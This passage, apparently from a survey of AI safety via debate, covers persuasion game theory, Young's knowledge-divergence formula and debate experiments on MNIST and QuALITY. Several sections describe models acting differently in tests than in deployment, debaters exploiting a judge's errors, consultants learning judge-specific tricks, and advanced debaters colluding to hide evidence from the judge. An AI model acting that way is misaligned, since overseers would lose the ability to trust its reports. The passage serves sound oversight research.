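The user also has to know the rule. In the proof, a provider that switches to an honest rule changes the outcome only because the user recognises the rule and relies on it. Suppose one model always reports the true passport wait and another always says two weeks. When the wait is two weeks, their answers are identical, so the user can tell the models apart only if she sees other cases and learns the true wait in them. Collina and colleagues suggest that users can learn a model's rule from how it has answered them and others in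 the past. That is plausible for passports, because travellers eventually find out how long the wait was. If nobody ever learns the facts, users cannot tell from even a long record of answers how often they were true. Publishing the weights would solve this only if someone could work out the rule from them.

Even with fixed weights, a provider can also change the hidden instructions that a model receives, and the model can behave differently in tests and in real use if it can tell tests from real use. Collina and colleagues expect the assumption that persuaders fix their disclosure rules in advance to become less realistic as AI agents keep more memory and adapt over time. They suggest that cheap talk may then be a better model.

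In Bayesian persuasion, the judge sees the persuaders' disclosure rules before choosing her best response. Debate training reverses this order when a developer trains debaters against a fixed judge, because the debaters adapt to how the judge decides. The debaters' weights become fixed only when training ends, and by then they may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Who makes sure the result is genuine?

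The prosecutor can choose a misleading test, but he cannot alter its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same even if he sees the result privately and can hide it, as long as the judge knows which test he ran and can verify anything he does say about the result. She can then treat silence as a sign that the result hurts his case, as with the courier's certificate.

Their real examples rely on outside institutions for this. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling any subjects, which makes the design harder to change later.

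If enforcement is imperfect, a test can quickly lose its value. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that follow the announced rule only with some probability and otherwise contain whatever message the interested party prefers. In the trial example, suppose the prosecutor orders a perfect test but can secretly change a certain share of the reports to "guilty". The judge then sees incriminating reports about all 30 guilty defendants and that share of the 70 innocent ones. Once the share exceeds three in seven, or about 43%, fewer than half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so she acquits everyone and the prosecutor does worse than if he had been unable to tamper with the reports.

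If he could rewrite every report, the reports would be cheap talk. Alice and Bob are in this position after the passport office deletes its backlog report. Bob can promise to state the true wait, but nothing forces his statement to match what he read, and Alice cannot order a test to settle the matter. Neither can guarantee the payoff from full revelation, so the first step of Ravindran and Cui's argument fails. Collina and colleagues' argument fails at a similar point, because a provider gains nothing by switching to an honest rule if the user cannot know that it has switched.

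Developers can come closer to these models by letting the debaters choose tests that the judge's own software runs. A debater might submit a database query or a piece of code, and the output would go straight to the judge. If one debater chose a misleading query, its opponent could ask for a better one. But this works only for facts that an available test can reveal, so it can't be used for the contents of a report that now exists only in the debaters' memories.

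## When the two debaters know different things

In most of the examples so far, Alice and Bob have read the same documents. Kovařík and Carey make the same kind of assumption in their formal model, where both debaters see the state of the world before they choose their answers. They mention an extension in which each debater observes the world imperfectly, and consider it particularly relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone should visit. This extension also fits debates between models from different companies, or between models that have read different files.

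When both debaters know a fact that nothing can verify, the minimax argument shows that the judge's verdict carries no information about that fact. The judge does no better if only one debater knows the fact, but sometimes does better if each debater knows a different part of the answer.

### Only one debater has read the report

Suppose only Bob read the passport office's backlog report before the office deleted it. He has to argue that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and Alice has to argue that it takes nine. Bob is being honest if the report gave the wait as two weeks, and lying if it gave nine.

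1. Alice doesn't know which Bob she faces, so she argues in the same way against both.
2. The judge hears only statements, so the same statements have the same chance of winning whichever Bob makes them.
3. Both Bobs can make any statement, so the best strategy for one is also the best for the other.

In equilibrium, Bob wins equally often whether he is honest or lying, because if the honest Bob won more often, the liar would copy him word for word. The verdict is therefore uninformative. This argument doesn't need the minimax theorem, and it holds even if Alice cares about something other than winning.

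*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) contains a related result about two experts who choose experiments and then advise a decision-maker. If either expert chooses an uninformative experiment, the decision-maker does no better than she would by acting on her initial beliefs.

An ignorant opponent is also a poor substitute for an informed one when the judge can check facts. In the hidden-string game, the judge can read any one of 1,024 bits, and Alice falsely claims that 530 of them are ones when the true count is 517. Bob would catch her every time if he had read the string, but if he hasn't, he can't tell which half contains the false count and has to pick at random. He can still reject any claim that a half contains more ones than bits, which forces Alice to spread her 13 extra ones over at least 13 positions. But his chance of reaching one of those positions may be as low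 as 13 in 1,024, or about 1.3%.

### Each debater holds half of the answer

Suppose a passport is equally likely to be at the north or the south office. The only available courier is also equally likely to be at either office, independently of where the passport is. The passport will arrive in time for a trip to Bali only if both are at the same office. Alice knows where the passport is and argues that it will be late. Bob knows where the courier is and argues that the passport will arrive in time. The judge has no way to verify what either of them says.

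The judge questions them in separate rooms, then rules for Bob if they name the same office and for Alice if they name different ones.

| | Bob tells the truth | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice tells the truth | Verdict always right | Verdict always wrong |
| Alice lies | Verdict always wrong | Verdict always right |

If both debaters are honest, the judge always learns the truth, even though nobody can check either claim. Each debater would be willing to lie but doesn't know which lie would help. If the passport is at the north office and Bob is honest, Alice expects him to say "north" half the time and "south" half the time, so she has a 50% chance of winning whichever office she names. Bob is in the same position. Neither gains by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. If both debaters knew both locations, the judge could do no better than guess.

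### Nothing to gain by lying, and nothing to lose

Alice wins half the time in all four cells of the table, so the reward gives her no reason to prefer the top row. Training would not push her towards honesty, and very small changes to the game can push her away from it.

For example, suppose the courier is at the north office 60% of the time. If Bob is honest, Alice can win 60% of debates by always saying "south", and the verdict is then right only half the time. There is still an equilibrium in which Alice tells the truth and Bob falsely says "south" in one-sixth of the cases where the courier is at the north office. Bob then names each office equally often, and the judge is right 90% of the time. But Bob would do just as well with any other rate of lying, so he has no clear reason to choose that one.

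The result also requires that the debaters answer without hearing each other and that Alice not be told she has the false side. If they took turns, as in an ordinary debate, Alice could wait for Bob to name an office and then name the other. If she were told she has the false side, she could work out that the courier is where the passport is, and again name the other office.

If the debate is zero-sum and nothing can verify the debaters' claims, even a cleverer judge can't solve this problem by making honesty strictly better for both of them. Suppose that under some rule for reaching a verdict, it is an equilibrium for both debaters to be honest, and Alice then wins with probability V.

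1. Alice could ignore her fact, draw another at random from the same distribution, and argue as she would if it were true. Her claims would then have no connection to Bob's fact. Let W be her chance of winning.
2. If Bob did this instead, his claims would have no connection to Alice's fact. The two debaters' claims would be statistically the same as in step 1, so Alice would again win with probability W.
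3. Alice must not gain by inventing her fact, so W cannot be more than V. Bob must not gain by inventing his, so W cannot be less than V.

So W equals V, and neither debater loses anything by making up a fact. This holds for any number of turns, even if the two facts are correlated. A developer could abandon the zero-sum reward and reward both debaters when their reports fit together. But if the facts are independent, as in the courier example, Alice's fact doesn't help her predict what Bob will say, so no reward based on their reports can make her strictly prefer the truth.

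Economists have found that dividing knowledge among advisers causes problems even when the advisers care about the decision. According to Valsecchi, Battaglini showed in 2004 that experts who observe the facts with independent errors cannot be induced to reveal everything they know, however many experts there are. The listener needs to combine their reports to average out the errors, but must also limit what each can report because their interests conflict. Valsecchi also describes a 1993 model by Austen-Smith in which two partly informed experts reveal more by speaking in turn than by speaking at once, the opposite of the courier example. The best speaking order therefore depends on how the experts' knowledge and interests are related.

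### Who should have to produce the proof?

If the debaters' evidence can't be faked, the judge can also learn from what they fail to show. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied an arbitrator who can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know. Unravelling fails, as it did when some couriers went uninspected, but Shin found equilibria in which the arbitrator follows a simple rule that accounts for how well informed each party is likely to be.

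Suppose half of all couriers have a licence, and an official record proves whether a particular courier has one. Bob, who argues that the courier is licensed, finds the record 80% of the time. Alice, who argues that the courier is not, finds it 30% of the time. Each shows the record to the judge only if it helps their case.

| | A debater shows the record | Nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 licensed couriers | 80 | 20 |
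| 100 unlicensed couriers | 30 | 70 |

The courier is unlicensed in 70 of the 90 cases where nobody shows the record. The judge should therefore put the burden of proof on Bob, which means ruling against him unless he produces the record. This leads to 20 mistakes in 200 cases, or 10%, while putting the burden on Alice would lead to 70, or 35%. Bob's silence is stronger evidence than Alice's because he would probably have found a favourable record if one existed.

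The example also illustrates why an arbitrator may do better by hearing the parties than by investigating, as Shin found in 1998. An arbitrator who looked for the record and found it 55% of the time, the average of the debaters' rates, would have to guess in the other 45% of cases and would be wrong in 22.5%. (If Alice and Bob were equally likely to find the record, the two methods would tie in this simplified example.)

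In a 1996 draft, Shin traced the advantage to increasing returns from improving one party's information. In the courier example, raising Bob's chance of finding the record from zero to 30% makes no difference, because the judge can already rely on Alice's silence. Each ten-point increase after that cuts the error rate by five percentage points. An arbitrator's own research does not have increasing returns of this kind. But when disclosure is expensive, Kartik and colleagues found that the decision-maker can be worse off if one party becomes more likely to have evidence.

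The judge also has to consider the evidence that both sides already have. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, studied negligence lawsuits in which the two sides share some evidence but may differ in their access to the rest. In one of their examples, the shared evidence is 1.72 times as likely if the defendant was careless as if the defendant took care. When both sides have equal access to the remaining evidence, the defendant has to produce more or lose. But if the plaintiff has an 80% chance of having that evidence and the defendant only 60%, the ratio falls to about 0.95 once the court allows for what each side would have shown, and the burden of producing more evidence moves to the plaintiff.

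Expectations about the burden can also be self-fulfilling. If producing evidence is costly and the defendant expects to win without it, the defendant's silence reveals little, so the court has no reason to rule against a silent defendant. If the defendant expects to lose by staying silent, silence reveals more, and the court has reason to rule against it. Demougin and Fluet suggest telling courts which side bears the burden, or letting judges announce during the trial how they will rule if neither side produces more evidence. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, found that barring one party from reporting can even help, because it puts the whole burden on the other. Barring a party does not help in this way in Shin's setting, where reporting is free.

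A developer who decides which files each debater receives can use that knowledge to set the burden of proof. This is harder for facts a model may have learned in training, since the developer may not know which model learned them. The burden is also useless if a debater can forge the record, because Bob would then always produce one.

### How much can a second model add?

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a formula for how much two models can gain by pooling their knowledge. It treats each possible answer as a point in a many-dimensional space. Each model can reach only a flat slice of that space, called a subspace. An arrow w, of length 1, points towards better answers, and an answer's score is how far it lies in that direction. The judge's standard is therefore linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of the answer's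 features.

The best score that model A can reach alone, K_A, is the length of the arrow's shadow on A's subspace. Model B may add directions at right angles to everything A can reach. The length of the arrow's shadow on these extra directions is η, which Young calls the private information value. If A is the stronger model, Pythagoras's theorem gives a pooled score of √(K_A² + η²), so the gain from debate is

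Δ = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A.

Suppose A scores 0.6 alone. If η is 0.1, pooling raises the score by about 0.008. If η is eight times as large, at 0.8, the pooled score is 1 and the gain is 0.4, almost fifty times the earlier gain.

When η is much smaller than K_A, the gain is approximately η²/(2K_A), and Young doubts that it would make a debate worthwhile. When η is much larger than K_A, the gain is close to η. The formula gives a smooth change between these regimes, although Young calls it a phase transition and places it where η and K_A are about equal.

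Young extends the formula to more than two models and finds diminishing returns. If one model scores 0.5 and each further model has an η of 0.5 relative to those already included, the pooled score is 0.71 with two models, 0.87 with three, and 1 with four.

### Would a debate reach the pooled answer?

The formula depends on the premise that a debate in equilibrium reaches the best answer available from the models' combined knowledge. Young builds this premise into the definition of the debate's score instead of deriving it from the debaters' incentives. The rest of the proof is geometry and would apply equally to two cooperating models. Young accepts that Δ is an upper bound on the value of debate and that trained debaters may fall short of it.

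Young gives an example in which the debaters are supposed to reveal what they know. Each model can reach one useful direction that the other cannot, and either direction alone gives a score of 0.71. A judge who sees both can combine them for a score of 1. Young argues that each model must reveal its direction or lose to the other's argument. But the example has no rule for which arguments win, so it doesn't prove that a model loses by withholding its direction. Young calls this a case of one-sided knowledge, although each model knows something the other doesn't.

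The judge in the model also scores every answer perfectly, so the debaters' private knowledge consists of good answers that the judge would recognise once shown them, like the prime factors of a large number. But in the courier example, the judge can't tell whether "the passport will arrive in time" is a good answer until someone truthfully reveals both locations. Young suggests that debate with a second, differently trained model could bring out a model's latent knowledge. In the SmartVault, however, if a second model reported a theft hidden by a faked camera feed, the owners couldn't check that claim either.

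Linear scoring is another limitation. If neither model can score above zero alone, the arrow is at right angles to both subspaces, and so to every combination of them, which makes the pooled score zero too. Under linear scoring, then, two pieces of knowledge that are worthless separately must also be worthless together. The courier example violates this rule, because either location alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, but both together show whether there is a match.

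Young constructs a similar case by dropping linear scoring. An answer's score is the lower of its scores on two features, and each model can supply only one feature. Each model scores zero alone, but together they can score above zero. Young defends linear scoring as a reasonable approximation for small changes near a good answer, but questions that require someone to combine two hidden facts often involve larger changes.

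### When rivalry prevents cooperation

Even a judge who recognises the combined answer needs the debaters to contribute their parts. Young studies this in a separate game, in which each model either shares its best private information or argues strategically for its own position. The answer scores R if both models share, P if neither does, and S if only one does, where R > P > S. Each model receives that score, plus a bonus λ if it argued strategically. Model A moves first, and model B sees A's choice before making its own.

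Suppose R is 1, P is 0.7 and S is 0.4.

| Bonus λ | If A shares, B will | A gets by sharing | A gets by arguing strategically | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Share | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Share | 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | Argue strategically | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The threshold is R − P, or 0.3 in this example. When the bonus is above the threshold, A does better by arguing strategically, and B then does the same. With a bonus of 0.4, B would have shared if A had shared first, but A has no reason to.

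This game is not zero-sum, because both models benefit from a better answer. A reward based only on winning lacks this shared benefit. Without the shared score in Young's game, any positive bonus leads both models to argue strategically. Combining the models' knowledge may therefore require developers to weaken the rivalry that gives debaters a reason to expose each other's lies. Young likewise suggests weaker adversarial incentives, or cooperative methods, for questions that require the models to combine what they know.

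### Two copies of one model

Under Young's formula, a debate between two copies of one model does no better than training a single model on AI feedback, because the copies have identical subspaces and η is zero. Young concludes that the complexity theorems about debate matter in practice only when the debaters know different things.

That conclusion follows only if the judge can already score every answer correctly. In the hidden-string game, Alice knows everything Bob knows, yet the judge still needs Bob to expose a false count. Kenton and colleagues' experiments also contradict the prediction that debate between copies adds nothing. Their critic was a copy of the solver, and it still helped keep the judge reliable.

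A copy can recognise a lie because it knows what its opponent knows, but it is much less likely to notice an honest mistake. If the model learned in training that expedited passports take two weeks, and the wait has since risen to nine, neither copy will dispute the old figure. A different model might have seen the new one. Young cites Goel and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the errors of leading models become more correlated as the models improve, and that diversity between models makes oversight better.

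A developer could instead give the same files to two differently trained models. Either could then recognise a lie about the files, though it would still need evidence to show the judge. Each might also correct mistakes that the other learned in training. But if Bob's model invented a fact and claimed to have learned it in training, Alice's model might not know whether to object.

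## Experiments in which debaters quote a source the judge has not read

Since 2018, researchers have tested debate by showing both debaters a source, such as a picture or a short story, and hiding it from the judge. In most of these experiments, the debaters can show the judge genuine pieces of the source. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about facts that a debater can withhold but not forge than about claims that nothing can verify.

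### A handwritten digit, six pixels at a time

Irving and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2018 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two programs saw an image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing four or six pixels in total, which they could choose but not alter. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The table shows how often it picked the right digit.

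| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its answer | Debate, liar names its answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a strict test because the honest program got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. Even so, making the liar name a digit first helped more than revealing two extra pixels. Without that rule, the liar may start by arguing for a 3 and switch to an 8 when the pixels no longer fit a 3.

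The programs had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so the lies were probably close to the best the rules allowed. None of the later experiments with stories came as close to optimal play.

Most of the successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore could not refute "8" by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke. Stories pose the same difficulty, since a debater cannot quote what a text leaves out.

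Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and may say whatever they like about it, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. If Alice names a pixel's colour and Bob does not reveal that pixel to disprove her, the judge can assume she is right. The judge can therefore use a long conversation without checking the claims in it, because a debater could have revealed a pixel to expose a lie. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they left formal tests to others.

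### Stories the judge could skim

Most later experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. In that time, the workers could open the whole story or click an extract to jump to its place in the text.

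The extracts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further. About half of the questions had the most tempting wrong answers, as measured by two different tests. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and extracts, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The order was the same on the other questions. Workers also tended to choose the answer with more extracts. When they could read the arguments too, each additional extract made them about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

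Since the two arguments were written independently, neither answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counterarguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. With the story and the extracts, judges were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counterarguments, but these differences were not statistically significant. (The judges could also abstain. When the researchers paid them more for abstaining if they were unsure, the arguments again made no significant difference.)

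In one debate, a writer claimed that an alien ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The quotation was genuine, but the writer had invented the bounty hunters. In the counterargument, the opposing writer pointed out that the story never mentions any bounty hunters, and quoted a line in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

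These stories were not private information by the ideal-reasoner test, because the judges had the full text and lacked only the time to read it. The experiments tested whether arguments help a hurried reader, and found that they did not.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Between February and August 2023, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team. At the start of a debate, the judge saw only a question and two possible answers, and in 91% of debates gave each answer an initial probability between 45% and 55%. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software highlighted the quotations to show the judge that they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each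 extra round.

The debaters earned points according to the final probability the judge gave their answer. The scale was logarithmic, so the game was not quite zero-sum. If the judge moved from 50% to 90%, one debater gained 0.85 points and the other lost about 2.3. The debaters still wanted to move the judge's estimate in opposite directions.

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies, some with people as the experts and some with OpenAI's GPT-4. The judges were always human.

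| Experts | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, debate clearly outperformed consultancy, although the evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.04). The two conditions also had a somewhat different mix of participants, because the researchers introduced consultancy only in June. Controlling for the judge left the p-value just below 0.05. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

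Debate showed no benefit when GPT-4 was the debater, perhaps because it debated badly. It quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated the same lines. It was also worse than people at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

On average, a human debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. The judge could trust those words, but everything else the debaters wrote was unverified, including who the characters were and what happened between the quoted scenes. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater needs fewer quotations because the judge can give some credit to a claim that an informed opponent has not refuted. As in the cat and dog game, the opponent's ability to produce evidence makes other claims more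 believable.

Judges most need an opposing debater when a claim is about what the story leaves out, because a single quoted line can disprove such a claim but no quotation can prove it. One piece of advice to dishonest consultants in the feedback sessions was to say that the text contained no evidence for the other answer when the judge asked for some. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

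### A true quotation that misled the judge

One published debate is about why Pashkov, a Soviet agent in the comic spy story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The dishonest debater had to argue that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started at 50% on each answer.

| Round | Honest debater's evidence | Dishonest debater's evidence | Judge's probability for the right answer |
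|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arrested Cubans say that "a fat little Russian" framed them | Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" | 30% |
| 2 | Pashkov describes himself as short and fat | Pashkov jokes with the Cubans about sending Latin American dictators to Siberia | 60% |
| 3 | Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and a captain later blames them for it | Pashkov pockets the invoice during the sale | 99% |

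The quotation about the United States is genuine and seems to answer the question. It misleads because Pashkov says it to men he is about to betray. The judge could be sure that the words were in the story, but not that the character meant them, and at first leaned towards the wrong answer. (The judge had also missed the honest debater's mention of the arms.)

After the second round, the judge asked the honest debater how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and asked the dishonest debater for more of the conversation in which Pashkov sold them the arms. The honest debater replied that this conversation came before the arrests, and quoted the passage about the planted invoice. The dishonest debater quoted more of the sale, including the line in which Pashkov takes the invoice. The judge noted that the dishonest debater had not contested any of the evidence for the frame-up.

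In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer using the same line about the United States. When the judge asked what evidence an opponent would use, the consultant admitted that the Cubans had been caught with arms, but left out the planted invoice and the Cubans' claim that a Russian had framed them. The judge had already seen the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice but never learned where he left it. After eleven rounds, including requests for the first and last 500 characters of the story, the judge assigned the wrong answer a 60% probability, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

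Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts cannot show how often a reply repairs the damage. The honest debater must also be skilled enough to repair it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

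The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know. The best strategies for both sides might lead to arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and the students may not have discovered every dishonest strategy. Their debates also depended on a few claims that a debater could support with a line of text, but an expert's intuition, learned from many examples, may have no such line to support it.

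### Model debaters and an automatic quotation check

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with language models as debaters and found a much larger benefit from debate than Michael and colleagues had found with GPT-4. A tool compared each quotation with the story and marked it verified only if it matched exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. Debates lasted three rounds, and word limits kept the amount the judge had to read the same in debate and consultancy.

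The experts were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions in a test that began in December 2023.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The people who had no help answered a separate set of 24 questions. The first column measures what a judge can guess from the question and the two answers. The model judge did no better than chance there, so it was probably not recalling the stories from its training data, which is a risk with old stories that are freely available online. Much of the gain from the first column to the last comes from learning something about the story, so the comparison with consultancy is a better measure of what an opponent adds.

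Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their debates succeeded where those of Parrish and colleagues failed: the judge could ask questions, the debaters had to expect further criticism, and the judge had no story to skim. Khan and colleagues' results are evidence against the first reason, at least when the debaters are models, because human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript.

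Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. This required no answer key. In a tournament between 20 debaters of varying strength, debaters had an advantage when they argued for the right answer, and the advantage grew with their overall skill. Judges were more accurate when they watched copies of a stronger debater argue against each other. But in consultancy, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

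Part of the explanation may be that stronger debaters showed more evidence. They used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations, so selecting for persuasiveness also favored debaters that showed the judge more of the source. Another possible explanation is that developers had trained these models to be honest. Models defending a wrong answer often conceded. The researchers adjusted the models' instructions to reduce this, but some of the advantage of arguing for the truth may still come from that training. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

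When human judges reached the wrong verdict, the usual cause was again a mistake by the honest debater, who had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of these cases. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for example because it depended on the story's mood or overall shape. Better debaters could fix the first problem, but the second limits what judges can verify with a quotation checker.

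Khan and colleagues state that their findings apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that makes it right, and the judge could not detect this. They add that future models may know things from training that no tool can easily verify. Even in their setting, model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, and accuracy was lower when the debaters could not quote.

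### Training debaters to win

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without changing the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a debater, which is closer to the original proposal. They used an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was small enough to train repeatedly. They again hid QuALITY stories from the judge and highlighted genuine quotations.

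1. The model debated a copy of itself, with each side giving two speeches.
2. Whenever it was one side's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. A judge model read the finished debates and gave a probability for each answer. The average probability for a side became the score of the speech that had led there.
4. Training made the model more likely to give the higher-scoring speech.

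The researchers trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts before using it as the judge, because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time when half of the consultants were wrong. The researchers never trained the debaters on which answers were correct.

During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). A consultant trained in a similar way also persuaded the judge more often, but with no clear effect on accuracy.

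Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with stronger versions of consultancy. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who may be right or wrong | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

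Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers. Consultants in the third row cannot see or answer each other's speeches, yet the judge does almost as well with them as with debaters. Even the remaining two-point gap may not come from refutation, because the debaters and consultants had also learned different habits in training. Debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for a reply, were as accurate as those with two. These results fit Milgrom and Roberts's argument for hearing opposed parties better than they fit Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

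Debate training encouraged disclosure. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words as before training, while the trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, although the consultant's results varied a great deal. The trained consultant took 98% of the quoted material in its second speech from its first. The debaters' win rates with the original judge and with a different, untrained judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

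The workers who favoured the answer with more extracts showed that more quotation does not always mean better evidence. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge, and that hiding a text from the judge may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability. Refutation played a minor role in their experiments, but their model was small even for 2024, and refutation may matter more with systems that are much better at finding flaws in an opponent's argument.

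### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly varied these designs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which modelled its debates on a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, tested debaters and judges of different strengths. The results followed a similar pattern on QuALITY and a set of logic problems, but the strength of the debaters and judges made little difference on a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper also notes that its simple form of debate assumes the debaters really oppose each other, and that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Two debaters who had both read a story could do this by agreeing not to quote an important line.

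*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that earlier researchers were wrong to compare debate with consultancy by judge accuracy. It proposes a different measure of how well a method favours the truth, which is equivalent to judge accuracy when two debaters speak simultaneously but not in consultancy. This criticism affects the gaps between debate and consultancy that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues reported, but not the finding that accuracy within debate rises as the debaters improve.

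*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a further criticism from 2024, that debaters' privileged access to the text and the use of verified quotations limit how fully these experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. The complexity theorems assume that the judge has the facts, as Elasky and colleagues' judges did. But experiments that hide the story are more relevant to a judge who lacks the facts.

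Claims about a story are unusually easy to verify, because whatever the narrator reports is normally true within the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead used disputed claims about the real world. Its debaters marked the text they relied on as evidence and gave the judge, who might have limited access to the evidence, the web address of each source. If a quoted page is wrong, the opponent must find a better source and convince the judge that it is better, whereas in "The Cool War" another line from the same story was enough.

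In October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* returned to fiction with detective stories. Two language models that have read the full story each accuse a different suspect, one of whom is guilty, before a judge who has not read it. They first describe the crime and the people involved, then present their arguments, and finally reply to each other. The rules require them to base their factual claims on the story, but the judge learns even the basic facts of the case from them. As its title indicates, the study concludes that cognitive biases undermine debate as a safety method. Such biases can lead a judge to give true evidence the wrong weight and reach a wrong verdict, even when both debaters keep to the facts.

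## Experiments that change or remove the judge's checks

In most of the QuALITY experiments, the judge could rely on quotations that software had matched to the story, so they provide little evidence about how debate works with weaker checks or none. Other researchers have varied what the judge can verify, or have removed the hidden text and used a judge less skilled than the debaters.

### With and without a hidden article

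Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations across nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three reading tasks, only the debaters saw an article, and a tool checked their quotations. Five tasks had no article and covered university subjects, maths, logic, hard science and common misconceptions. The ninth included images, which the judge could also see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

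Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than alone.

| Judge | Reading tasks with a hidden article | Text questions with no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
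| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the reading tasks, a judge without the article or a debate has to guess, so almost any genuine quotation helps. Every judge did better when it read the article than when it judged a debate. Debate therefore passed on only part of the information, and did so less efficiently than giving the judge the article.

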